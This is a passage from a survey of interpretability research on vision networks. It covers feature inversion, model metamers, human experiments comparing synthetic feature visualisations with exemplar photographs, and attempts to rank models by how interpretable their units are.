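A search with the penalty λ(x₁² + x₂²) ends at x₁ = x₂ = 1/(2 + λ), which approaches (0.5, 0.5) as λ shrinks. This limit is the matching image with the smallest norm, and it is an even grey, although the original had one bright pixel and one dark one. Without a penalty, the result depends on the starting noise. Each step changes both pixels by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed, and a search that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3).

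A decoder's output depends on its training images. If a layer keeps only the sum of two pixels, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common in training, the decoder learns to output (0.5, 0.5), an image that never occurs. If every training image with a sum of 1 is (1, 0), it outputs (1, 0), a perfect copy. The layer keeps the same information in both cases, so the difference comes from the training set. A decoder built to generate realistic images would output either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Its output would always be sharp, but it would be wrong half the time if the two originals were equally common.

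Current generative decoders work in this last way. *FeatInv* (2025) uses a diffusion model to learn a probabilistic mapping from activations to images. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) state that restoring an image from features requires generating plausible detail. They point out that research on inversion has moved from interpretability towards privacy, because some cameras and phones send a network's activations to a server instead of the image. They aim to give people and other vision models a usable picture, so invented detail is acceptable.

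An intermediate step in their method is more interesting for interpretability than the finished image. Before the method generates an image, one network predicts the average of the images that fit the activations, along with a covariance matrix that records how the uncertain values vary together. The network works on a compressed code of the image, and the matrix covers only nearby positions. For the two-pixel layer with equally common originals, the average is (0.5, 0.5), each pixel has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.25. The variance of the sum is then 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, while that of the difference is 1. This shows that the layer keeps the sum and loses the difference, which no single reconstruction can show.

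A poor reconstruction can also mean that the search for a matching image failed. In *Readout Representation* (2025), optimisation was unstable for CLIP and often returned an image of a single colour, whichever layer it started from. CLIP can recognise objects, so its layers must retain more information about a photograph than those reconstructions show.

### Transformers and newer image models

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained decoders to rebuild images from the activations of four transformers. The clearest contrast was between a vision transformer that classifies images and DETR, a model that finds and labels objects. Reconstructions from the vision transformer kept their shapes, detail and colours through to the end of the network, while those from DETR drifted towards typical examples of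 the objects. When the researchers recoloured a stop sign green, it stayed green in reconstructions from DETR's early stages but turned red in those from its late stages. A giraffe converted to greyscale was reconstructed in yellow.

From these images they predicted that DETR would be less sensitive to colour, and they tested this by recolouring whole photographs. This lowered the vision transformer's accuracy but not DETR's performance. The comparison is rough because the two models do different tasks on different datasets, but the recolouring test measured their behaviour without relying on reconstructions.

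The red stop sign shows that DETR's late stages had lost the green, but those stages need not have contained red, since the decoder could have learned from photographs that stop signs are red. In another case, a person wearing a tie was reconstructed in a suit. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that DETR has learned which things occur together, but the suit, like the grass around a mower, could come from the decoder's training photographs.

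How the decoders were trained also affected the reconstructed images. A single decoder trained to map DETR's late activations straight to pixels filled the gaps with grey. A chain of smaller decoders, each trained to undo one stage, produced more saturated images with recognisable objects, although their average squared pixel error was higher (0.094 versus 0.064).

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, used decoders to compare SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP2. SigLIP was trained only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. Decoders trained in the same way on 115,000 photographs produced reconstructions closer to the originals from SigLIP2's activations than from SigLIP's, at all four image sizes tested. The researchers attribute this to the extra training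 tasks, which is plausible, but SigLIP2's training text was also multilingual, while SigLIP's was English. The comparison measures how much one kind of decoder can recover, which may be less than the activations contain.

Their colour experiment gives firmer evidence. They used 1,024 photographs to find a rotation of SigLIP2's features that corresponds to swapping red and blue. When they applied it to the features of new photographs, the decoder produced almost the same images as it did when they swapped the colours in the photographs themselves. The decoder was trained without the rotation, so the result supports the claim that the features represent this colour swap as a rotation.

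### Can people recognise what the network treats as the same?

Most of these methods use a prior, which makes the images easier to look at but hides some of what the network ignores. Model metamers are generated without one. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to people. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), Feather, Durango and colleagues generated such images by gradient descent from noise. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested people on metamers from many more networks.

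The researchers used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories. For each photograph, they started from noise and adjusted the image over 24,000 steps to match the photograph's activations at a chosen stage of the network, with no penalty for looking unnatural. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than the activations of random pairs of images matched each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the photograph. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. With ordinary photographs, people in an earlier laboratory version were right about 89% of the time, and online participants did at least as well. The 12 image experiments included 270 people in total.

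Metamers from early stages closely resembled the photographs. People got worse at recognising metamers from later stages, and were close to guessing at the last ones. This held for all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on larger datasets. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. The wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so people weren't consistently seeing some other object.

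Feather and colleagues then tested whether changes to training or architecture would help.

| Change to the network | People's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Near guessing at the last stages; better at some intermediate stages in some networks |
| Training on images with altered textures | No detectable change |
| Training on images with random perturbations | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
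| Adversarial training, on images altered to fool the network | Clearly better at late stages, but still below photographs |
| Smoothing signals before the network shrinks its grids | Much better at intermediate stages, little change at the last |

Resistance to adversarial images does not by itself explain why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant).

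The researchers also added Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to the search for a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting images, but fewer than for an adversarially trained network. The network was unchanged, so the gain came entirely from the penalties. Such penalties probably also account for some of the recognisable content in earlier inversion work.

These results show that the networks' late stages respond almost identically to a photograph of a dog and to some images in which people can't see a dog. Later stages can't recover a difference that an earlier stage has erased. Starting noise can survive in a metamer wherever it doesn't affect the layer's activations, as in the two-pixel search without a penalty, so a metamer's noisy look doesn't mean that the network detects noise.

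Much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across 219 network stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely those that people recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, and found that matching several networks at once makes them more recognisable. However, it scored recognition with classifiers rather than people, and some of its transformer metamers that looked natural scored poorly.

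Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, found that the benefit of adversarial training shrank in deeper layers. They searched for images that changed a chosen layer's activations as much as possible while preserving the response of a class unit, and asked 25 people to pick the class from 12 options. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall, but they became harder to recognise as the chosen layer got deeper, while those from the standard network became easier. The test is looser than matching a whole layer, and when the researchers changed the pixels directly, the class unit's activation fell by 34% on average. They also used an image generator trained on photographs, which reintroduced a prior.

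A metamer test can rule a network out as a model of human vision, but passing it is little evidence that the network is a good model. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that copied its input would pass. The search also doesn't sample all matching images evenly, so the results can't show how often a network's peculiar invariances matter for ordinary photographs.

The test also does not measure usefulness, because participants were asked to name the object in an image, not to predict what the network would do. A network with recognisable metamers may share more of its invariances with people, but finding out whether people can predict its behaviour any better would require asking them about the network.

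## Do feature visualisations help people predict what a unit will do?

A research group centred on the University of Tübingen ran the two main experiments on this question, in 2020 and 2021. Participants studied pictures illustrating what a hidden unit of Inception V1 responds to, then predicted how the unit would respond to new photographs. Synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization* helped, but exemplars, which a researcher can simply look up in a dataset, helped at least as much.

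### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues showed participants 18 reference images for each unit, with nine that activated it as strongly as possible on one side of the screen and nine that activated it as weakly as possible on the other. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and participants had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. They had unlimited time, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and learned the correct answer after each choice. Guessing would be right half the time.

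In one condition, participants saw 18 synthetic reference images, nine generated to maximise the unit's activation and nine to minimise it. In another, they saw 18 ImageNet photographs. In a control condition, they saw no reference images.

Ten people who already knew about convolutional networks took part in the first study, in a laboratory. They worked through 45 units from nine blocks of layers. Each person did the task with synthetic reference images, with real photographs as references and with no references, and saw different photographs in each condition. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with real photographs and close to 50% with no references. When they answered correctly, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. They missed only two of the 180 trials that had an obvious answer because one of the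 two photographs was a copy of a reference image, so they were paying attention.

These scores include correct guesses. If people either know the answer or guess at random between two options, a score of p means that they knew the answer on a fraction 2p − 1 of the trials. By this rough measure, they knew it on 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs.

The second laboratory study, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied how many reference images people saw. With only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Adding more images, or adding weakly activating ones, improved accuracy in both conditions, but more so with photographs.

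This study also tested whether people need expertise to interpret synthetic images. The 10 experts and 13 lay participants did about equally well (p = 0.44). The experts knew convolutional networks, and most knew feature visualisation, but none had spent hours studying the units in the test, as a researcher studying a network might.

Another worry was that published feature visualisations show only the clearest units. The first study therefore included nine units that the researchers picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units. The difference was not significant for synthetic images or photographs separately, but it was when Borowski and colleagues pooled the two conditions (p = 0.035). Nine units are too few to measure a small effect well, but a large one would probably have been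 visible.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online with 260 participants before the main experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They tested only one type of unit and showed each person only one kind of reference image.

| Study | Participants | References per trial | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
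| First laboratory study | 10 | 18 | 82% | 92% |
| Second laboratory study | 23 | 18 | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory study | 23 | 1 | 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 260 | 18 | 65% | 84% |

Photographs scored higher than synthetic images every time, by 8 to 19 points. The score for synthetic images was much less stable. With the same method and the same number of references, it fell from 82% in the first study to 65% online. The often-quoted 82% is the highest of the three estimates.

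Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were. Before the main trials, they saw synthetic images and exemplar photographs for three of the units that the method's developers had presented as interpretable. They rated how well the synthetic images explained the photographs on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero. A few people said the synthetic images were exhausting to understand.

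### Did the task favour photographs?

In each trial, one photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 by how strongly it activated the unit, and the other ranked in the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to estimate the best performance people could reach, so the 82% accuracy may not hold for ordinary photographs.

Real references may also have had an advantage because the correct answer was always a real photograph. Suppose a unit responds to beaks, and its exemplars all show birds on branches. The next photograph in the ranking probably shows a bird on a branch too, so a participant who wrongly believes that the unit detects branches will still pick it. In this task, the incidental content that is supposed to make exemplars misleading helps people find the right answer. A synthetic image that showed only a beak would describe the unit better but give participants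 fewer clues.

Participants could also answer correctly by recognising the weakly activating photograph and ruling it out. Some said this made the choice trivial, and Colin and colleagues later confirmed that people can beat chance on this kind of task by elimination.

Another difference was that the synthetic images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. To remove this difference, Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation as soon as an image activated its unit as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful, so the researchers did not use them in the main comparison.

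Borowski and colleagues respond to the charge of unfairness by pointing out that the main purpose of explaining a network is to understand how it behaves on natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualisation say that not relying on natural images is an advantage, because it should make the pictures more precise. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict which photographs will activate a unit. But people can predict this from a correlation, as in the example of the branches. The experiment does not establish whether either kind of picture helps people understand what causes the unit to respond.

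### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a test of causal understanding in response to comments on the first experiment, including some from Chris Olah, the lead author of *Feature Visualization*. A participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and a new photograph that also activated it strongly. Below the photograph were two copies of it, each with a plain square covering a different part. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

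To place the squares, the researchers calculated the unit's activation with a square at every possible position, then chose the positions that gave the highest and lowest activation. If the unit responds to beaks, one square might cover the bird's head and the other the branch. Someone who thought the unit detected branches would choose the wrong copy. Matching the general look of the references wouldn't help, because both copies came from the same photograph.

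Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 units with five groups of 50 online participants. Each group saw a different kind of reference:

- synthetic images
- exemplars
- a mixture of five exemplars and four synthetic images
- exemplars with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no references.

Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images (the paper's abstract gives 68%), between 66% and 67% with the three alternatives, and 60% with no references. All four kinds of image improved accuracy significantly compared with no references, but none was significantly better than another. With the same correction for guessing, people knew the answer on 20% of trials without references and on 34% with synthetic images. Synthetic images therefore helped people know the answer on only about a sixth of the trials on which they would otherwise have guessed.

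People can beat chance without reference images because units tend to respond to prominent things. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that someone would score 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, and the same by always choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast. Neither rule uses information about the unit, but both scored within about four percentage points of people who had studied reference images for it.

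Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. People who saw references had to get every trial in a practice block right before starting, and the researchers excluded anyone who rushed or failed too many obvious trials. The two lead researchers also did the task in all five conditions and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The researchers also checked the photographs and found that the references seldom belonged to the same ImageNet class as the test photograph, so participants couldn't do well just by matching classes. The squares had little effect on the network's overall predictions.

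People's accuracy depended more on which unit was tested than on which reference images they saw. For most units, accuracy was close to chance with any of the references. A few units were easy, such as one in a late layer that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for one unit in an early layer, people did clearly worse than chance. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, and in some trials the difference was small.

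This makes the similar scores harder to interpret. The blurred exemplars showed participants which part of each reference photograph mattered most, using the same kind of calculation that determined the correct answer, yet people did no better with them than with whole photographs. This may be because the units respond to things people can't easily recognise. If so, no picture would have helped much, and the task was poor at distinguishing good pictures from mediocre ones.

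The margins of error were about four points for synthetic images and three for some of the alternatives, so the true difference between two kinds of picture could be around five points in either direction. That is nearly as large as the seven points that synthetic images gained over no references. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for synthetic images over exemplars, but a modest one remains possible.

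*Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, later said that feature visualisation conveyed no more information than simple baselines in these two experiments. This is correct if the baseline is a set of exemplars. But the synthetic images did convey some information, since people did better with them than without references in both experiments.

### Should researchers use both?

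*Feature Visualization* argued that optimised images can show what a unit responds to more precisely than photographs can. Dog eyes nearly always appear in photographs with the rest of the dog's face, so photographs can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face, but an optimised image should.

The occlusion experiment tests this claim only coarsely. Each square was 90 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide, covering about 16% of it. A square that size will often hide a dog's eyes and much of its face. The experiment can show whether people know that the unit responds to the dog and not to the lawn, but exemplars may already be enough to teach them that. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of a fixed size limits the test's precision. A more precise test would remove only the eyes from one copy of the image and only the muzzle from the other.

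Defenders of the method also say that synthetic images were never meant to replace exemplars. They consider it misguided to test one against the other, because researchers normally look at both, as they did for unit 143.

The mixed condition in the occlusion experiment is the most direct evidence on this argument. People who saw both synthetic images and exemplars did no better than people who saw only exemplars. However, both groups saw nine reference images, so the synthetic images replaced four exemplars. The result suggests that this replacement made little difference, but it doesn't show what would happen if people saw synthetic images in addition to nine exemplars.

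Results for two units in Borowski and colleagues' first study suggest that synthetic images and photographs may fail to help people with different units. For one unit, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For the other, the numbers were reversed. With ten answers per condition and 45 units, some reversals like this would happen by chance, so testing for a real pattern would require a larger study designed to look for it.

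The online participants typically spent about four to nine seconds on a trial, whereas a researcher may spend much longer on a unit, use the pictures to form a hypothesis and then test it in other ways. Synthetic images could help suggest hypotheses even if they don't help with a quick choice between two photographs. But a researcher who is going to check each hypothesis against exemplars anyway might do just as well to start with the exemplars. The Tübingen experiments did not test this. They did not compare how often researchers with both kinds of picture and researchers with only exemplars reach a correct description of a unit.

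In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) gave participants five sets of exemplars to match, aiming to find an upper limit on how much synthetic images can explain. If people can't tell which photographs belong with a unit's synthetic images, they are unlikely to be able to use those images to predict anything more difficult. The researchers concluded, as their title states, that the synthetic images are not a sufficient explanation. Every set of exemplars activates some unit strongly, so participants can't succeed merely by telling images that activate a unit strongly from those that don't, which was a weakness of the earlier photograph task.

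### Have newer methods beaten exemplars?

Exemplars outperformed the 2017 method, but better methods now exist, so the result might not apply to them. Several researchers have tested newer methods on people, but mostly by comparing them with other synthetic images rather than with exemplars.

MACO beat the 2017 method on a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task. That experiment had no exemplar condition, so it doesn't show whether MACO would also have beaten photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the units came from the output layer. This may have made the test easier, because someone who recognises a fish in the synthetic image can choose the copy where the fish is visible, whereas a hidden unit often has no such obvious object.

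In their 2026 study of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues showed every participant a MACO image together with nine exemplars and heatmaps of where the feature fired. This is close to how researchers use the pictures in practice, but it doesn't show how much the synthetic image contributed. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) tested channels without feature visualisations. Participants saw a cluster of 24 images from one extreme of a channel's range and chose which of two other clusters of 24 matched it. The alternative came from the opposite extreme. This test can show whether a channel has a recognisable theme, but not whether a synthetic image would reveal it.

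VITAL's forced-choice study also compared only synthetic methods. A comparison with exemplars would be especially informative because VITAL uses real image patches as references for a hidden unit, and people could look at those patches directly. The synthetic image is worth making only if it is quicker to understand or shows something the patches don't.

Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly synthetic images and exemplars activated 90 hidden units of ResNet50. Their measure amounts to the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image activates a unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from its top 50. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the 2017 method and 0.26 for MACO. The two older methods usually produced weaker responses than the top photographs, whereas Borowski and colleagues' synthetic images had activated units in Inception V1 about ten times more strongly than their photographs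 did. The studies used different networks and settings, and Görgün and colleagues measured only the network's response, not how much people learned from the images.

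## Can models be ranked by how interpretable their features are?

The Tübingen experiments compared kinds of picture on a single network. Researchers have also kept the kind of picture fixed and compared networks. A reliable ranking would help someone choose between two equally accurate models when people need to check how the model reaches its answers. It would also show whether more capable models are harder to understand. The published rankings disagree, largely because each study measures interpretability differently.

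### Matching units to labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared networks by matching their units to labelled concepts. They assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each unit, the method marks every place in the collection where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares the marked area M with the area L that carries a given label, such as "dog":

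IoU = (area in both M and L) / (area in M or L or both)

This is the same ratio used to choose "pet" as the best description in the example from Oikarinen and colleagues, but calculated over pixels instead of whole photographs. A unit counts as a detector of the concept for which its ratio is highest, provided that ratio exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

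M covers only about 0.5% of the collection, so a threshold of 0.04 can be hard to reach. If a concept covers 10% of the collection, even a unit that fires on nothing else can score at most about 0.05. The ratio therefore depends on how common a concept is as well as on how well the unit detects it.

By this count, ResNet had the most interpretable last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But a layer with more units has more chances to match a label. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it detected more concepts, but the network was no more accurate. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass even the 0.04 threshold, and that up to 37 of them share the label "airplane".

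The list of labels also limits the score, because a unit counts as uninterpretable if it detects something that people would recognise but that has no label in Broden. Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for an AlexNet, using only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of units and a label written by a person for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

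In another experiment in the paper, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, replacing each of its 256 units with a random mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, and a matching change to the next layer would leave the network's outputs unchanged. Yet the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that AlexNet's individual units match concepts better than random directions do. It also means that a ranking that tests units one at a time could place a network far lower than another that represents the same concepts no more clearly, because the first network's features don't line up with single units.

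### Nine models and 767 units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ranked nine models by how well people predict what activates their units. It used the forced-choice task from the 2020 Tübingen experiment, which places strongly and weakly activating reference images on either side of two test photographs. The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. The set included two vision transformers, two models pretrained on 400 million images, and an adversarially trained ResNet50.

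The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and collected 30 answers per unit for each kind of reference. Including extra units for harder versions of the task, they tested 767 units and recorded more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed quality checks.

When people were given exemplars as references, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest architecture in the group, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower. Larger networks and larger training sets did not improve interpretability.

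The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 units per model, this implies a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points on the difference between two models. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it can't rank models that are a few points apart.

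Seven of the models were also tested with synthetic images, which helped people less than exemplars did for every model. Synthetic images from the adversarially trained ResNet50 helped more than those from the ordinary ResNet50. To avoid tuning each model by eye, the researchers automated the most important settings. For each unit, they searched for the strongest penalty on similarity between images at which the images still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph did. The two transformers have no scores for synthetic images because the researchers found no method for transformers that they considered sound.

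The 80% figure applies to an easy version of the task, with test photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two models with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with exemplars and almost to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to interpret in the first version often weren't in the harder ones, so a ranking based on extremes may not hold for less extreme photographs.

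People can also score highly without understanding a unit precisely. Oikarinen and colleagues classify this task as a version of AUC, a standard measure of how well a description separates images that activate a unit from images that don't. They tested such measures by randomly deleting half the labels from a correct description, or adding extra ones. A reliable measure should then give a lower score, but AUC failed this check. Two models could therefore get similar scores even if people understood one model's units much more precisely.

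### Replacing participants with a similarity model

The 2023 paper estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task with a Machine Interpretability Score. The score uses DreamSim, a model that compares two images by their representations in several vision networks. DreamSim's developers adjusted it to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

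Let q⁺ be the test photograph that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the one that activates it weakly. E⁺ and E⁻ are the two sets of reference images, and s(q, E) is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The method first calculates how much more each photograph resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

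The probability of a correct choice is then σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number t into a probability. The unit's score is the average over 20 pairs of photographs. The researchers fitted α, the only free parameter, to 5% of the units that people had judged. The paper gives α as 0.16, but the researchers presumably divided by 0.16, because DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1 and multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a probability above 0.66.

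Suppose a unit detects beaks. A photograph of a bird has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating references and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, so Δ⁺ is 0.20. A photograph of a lorry has similarities of 0.25 and 0.35, so Δ⁻ is −0.10. The difference is 0.30, and dividing it by 0.16 and applying the logistic function gives a probability of 0.87.

Across the nine models from 2023, the average score correlated at 0.98 with people's accuracy. That figure is probably inflated, because two of the models appear several times, apparently once per difficulty level, and difficulty changed people's accuracy much more than the choice of model did. The correlation for individual units was 0.80, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that random variation in people's answers would limit any measure to about 0.82. An earlier version of the idea, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual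 Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), used an older similarity model and agreed with people mainly on a ResNet50's early layers.

The researchers also tested whether the score could predict how well people would do on new units. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks, then gave the task to 236 new participants. People did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring units. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, but it shows only that the score predicts performance on this task.

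They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). The best units were about equally interpretable in most models, and the models differed mainly in their worst units.

GoogLeNet came third of four in *Network Dissection*. This is compatible with the 2024 result because the two measures reward different things. If ten units all detect the same shade of blue, *Network Dissection* counts one concept, while the 2024 measure gives all ten a high score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which uses another set of automated measures also checked against people, found that vision transformers usually score low. So do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, a description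 that fits GoogLeNet.

Units can also score above chance on the 2024 measure without having learned anything. Those of a ResNet50 with random weights did, apparently because many of them respond to colour. The network's score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network learns simple detectors first and gradually replaces them with more complex ones, which people find harder to interpret. If so, a falling score could mean that the network is learning subtler features that may be just as coherent.

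### When chance is not 50%

In the forced-choice task, participants can sometimes rule out the wrong photograph, for example because it and the weakly activating references all show corn. Colin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They repeated the 2023 task for ResNet50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about what the unit detects, so anyone relying on them alone should be right half the time.

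Elimination helped with both models, more so with ResNet50. For ResNet50, 62 participants were right on 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right on 53.6% of 1,840 trials (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%).

The formula for the 2024 measure has the same weakness. If Δ⁺ is zero, the strongly activating photograph is equally similar to both sets of references. But if the other photograph is more similar to the weakly activating references, with Δ⁻ at −0.10, the formula still gives a 0.65 probability of a correct choice.

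In 2023, ResNet50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline from its score, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Another common correction for guessing gives a different result.

| | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy, p | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references, c | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, p − c | 23 points | 26 points |
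| Usual correction, (p − c)/(1 − c) | 0.58 | 0.57 |

(Colin and colleagues give the second difference as 27 points, presumably from unrounded scores.)

The usual correction assumes that a participant knows the answer on a fraction k of trials and answers the rest correctly at the baseline rate c. Overall accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives (p − c)/(1 − c). When c is 0.5, this becomes the earlier formula, 2p − 1. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* describes the formula as widely used and derives it from a model in which a person either detects something or doesn't.

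Under the same assumption, the difference p − c equals k(1 − c). If people understand two models' units equally often, the model with the higher baseline gets a smaller difference because it has less room for improvement. This explains almost all of the apparent reversal. The remaining gap of 0.01 in favour of ResNet50 means little, because varying either baseline within its confidence interval gives values from about 0.55 to 0.59 for both models.

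Neither correction is clearly right. People can partly understand a unit, and a participant with useful references may rely on elimination less often than one without them. Whether elimination counts as guessing is also debatable, since someone who knows that a unit doesn't respond to corn knows something about it. The control shows that raw scores can't establish which of the two models is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier.

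### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) had already compared such features with single units in convolutional networks. According to the 2026 paper, that study found that testing single units can hide differences between models, because superposition affects some models more than others.

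The evidence that sparse autoencoders produce clearer features is fairly good, but it varies with the layer and the measure. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-experts rated features and single units without knowing which was which, and both groups found the features more interpretable in every layer. On the 2024 automated measure, sparse autoencoders brought little benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91, but they raised the score of a ResNet50 layer from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

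The 2026 study compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models, which are trained on large general collections for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. All four foundation models were about the size of ViT-B.

To choose comparable features, the researchers used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and picked the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine exemplars and their heatmaps.

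In the first task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. The answer key was a saliency map made with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. Let p now stand for the fraction of the map's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m for the fraction with a value below the map's average. The score is

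s = 0.5 p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

so a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. If 80% of pixels are below average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. If only half are below average, the same click scores 0.9.

In the second task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP then measured how well each description matched small crops from the nine exemplars, which the paper calls plausibility. Mismatched descriptions and images scored 0.19 on average. A separate language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, which the paper calls agreement.

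The researchers recruited about 440 people and kept about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives median scores for the clicking task on a scale of 0 to 100. The HSIC column gives scores for the same clicks when a different saliency method determines the correct answers.

| Model | Clicking (RISE) | Clicking (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
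| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

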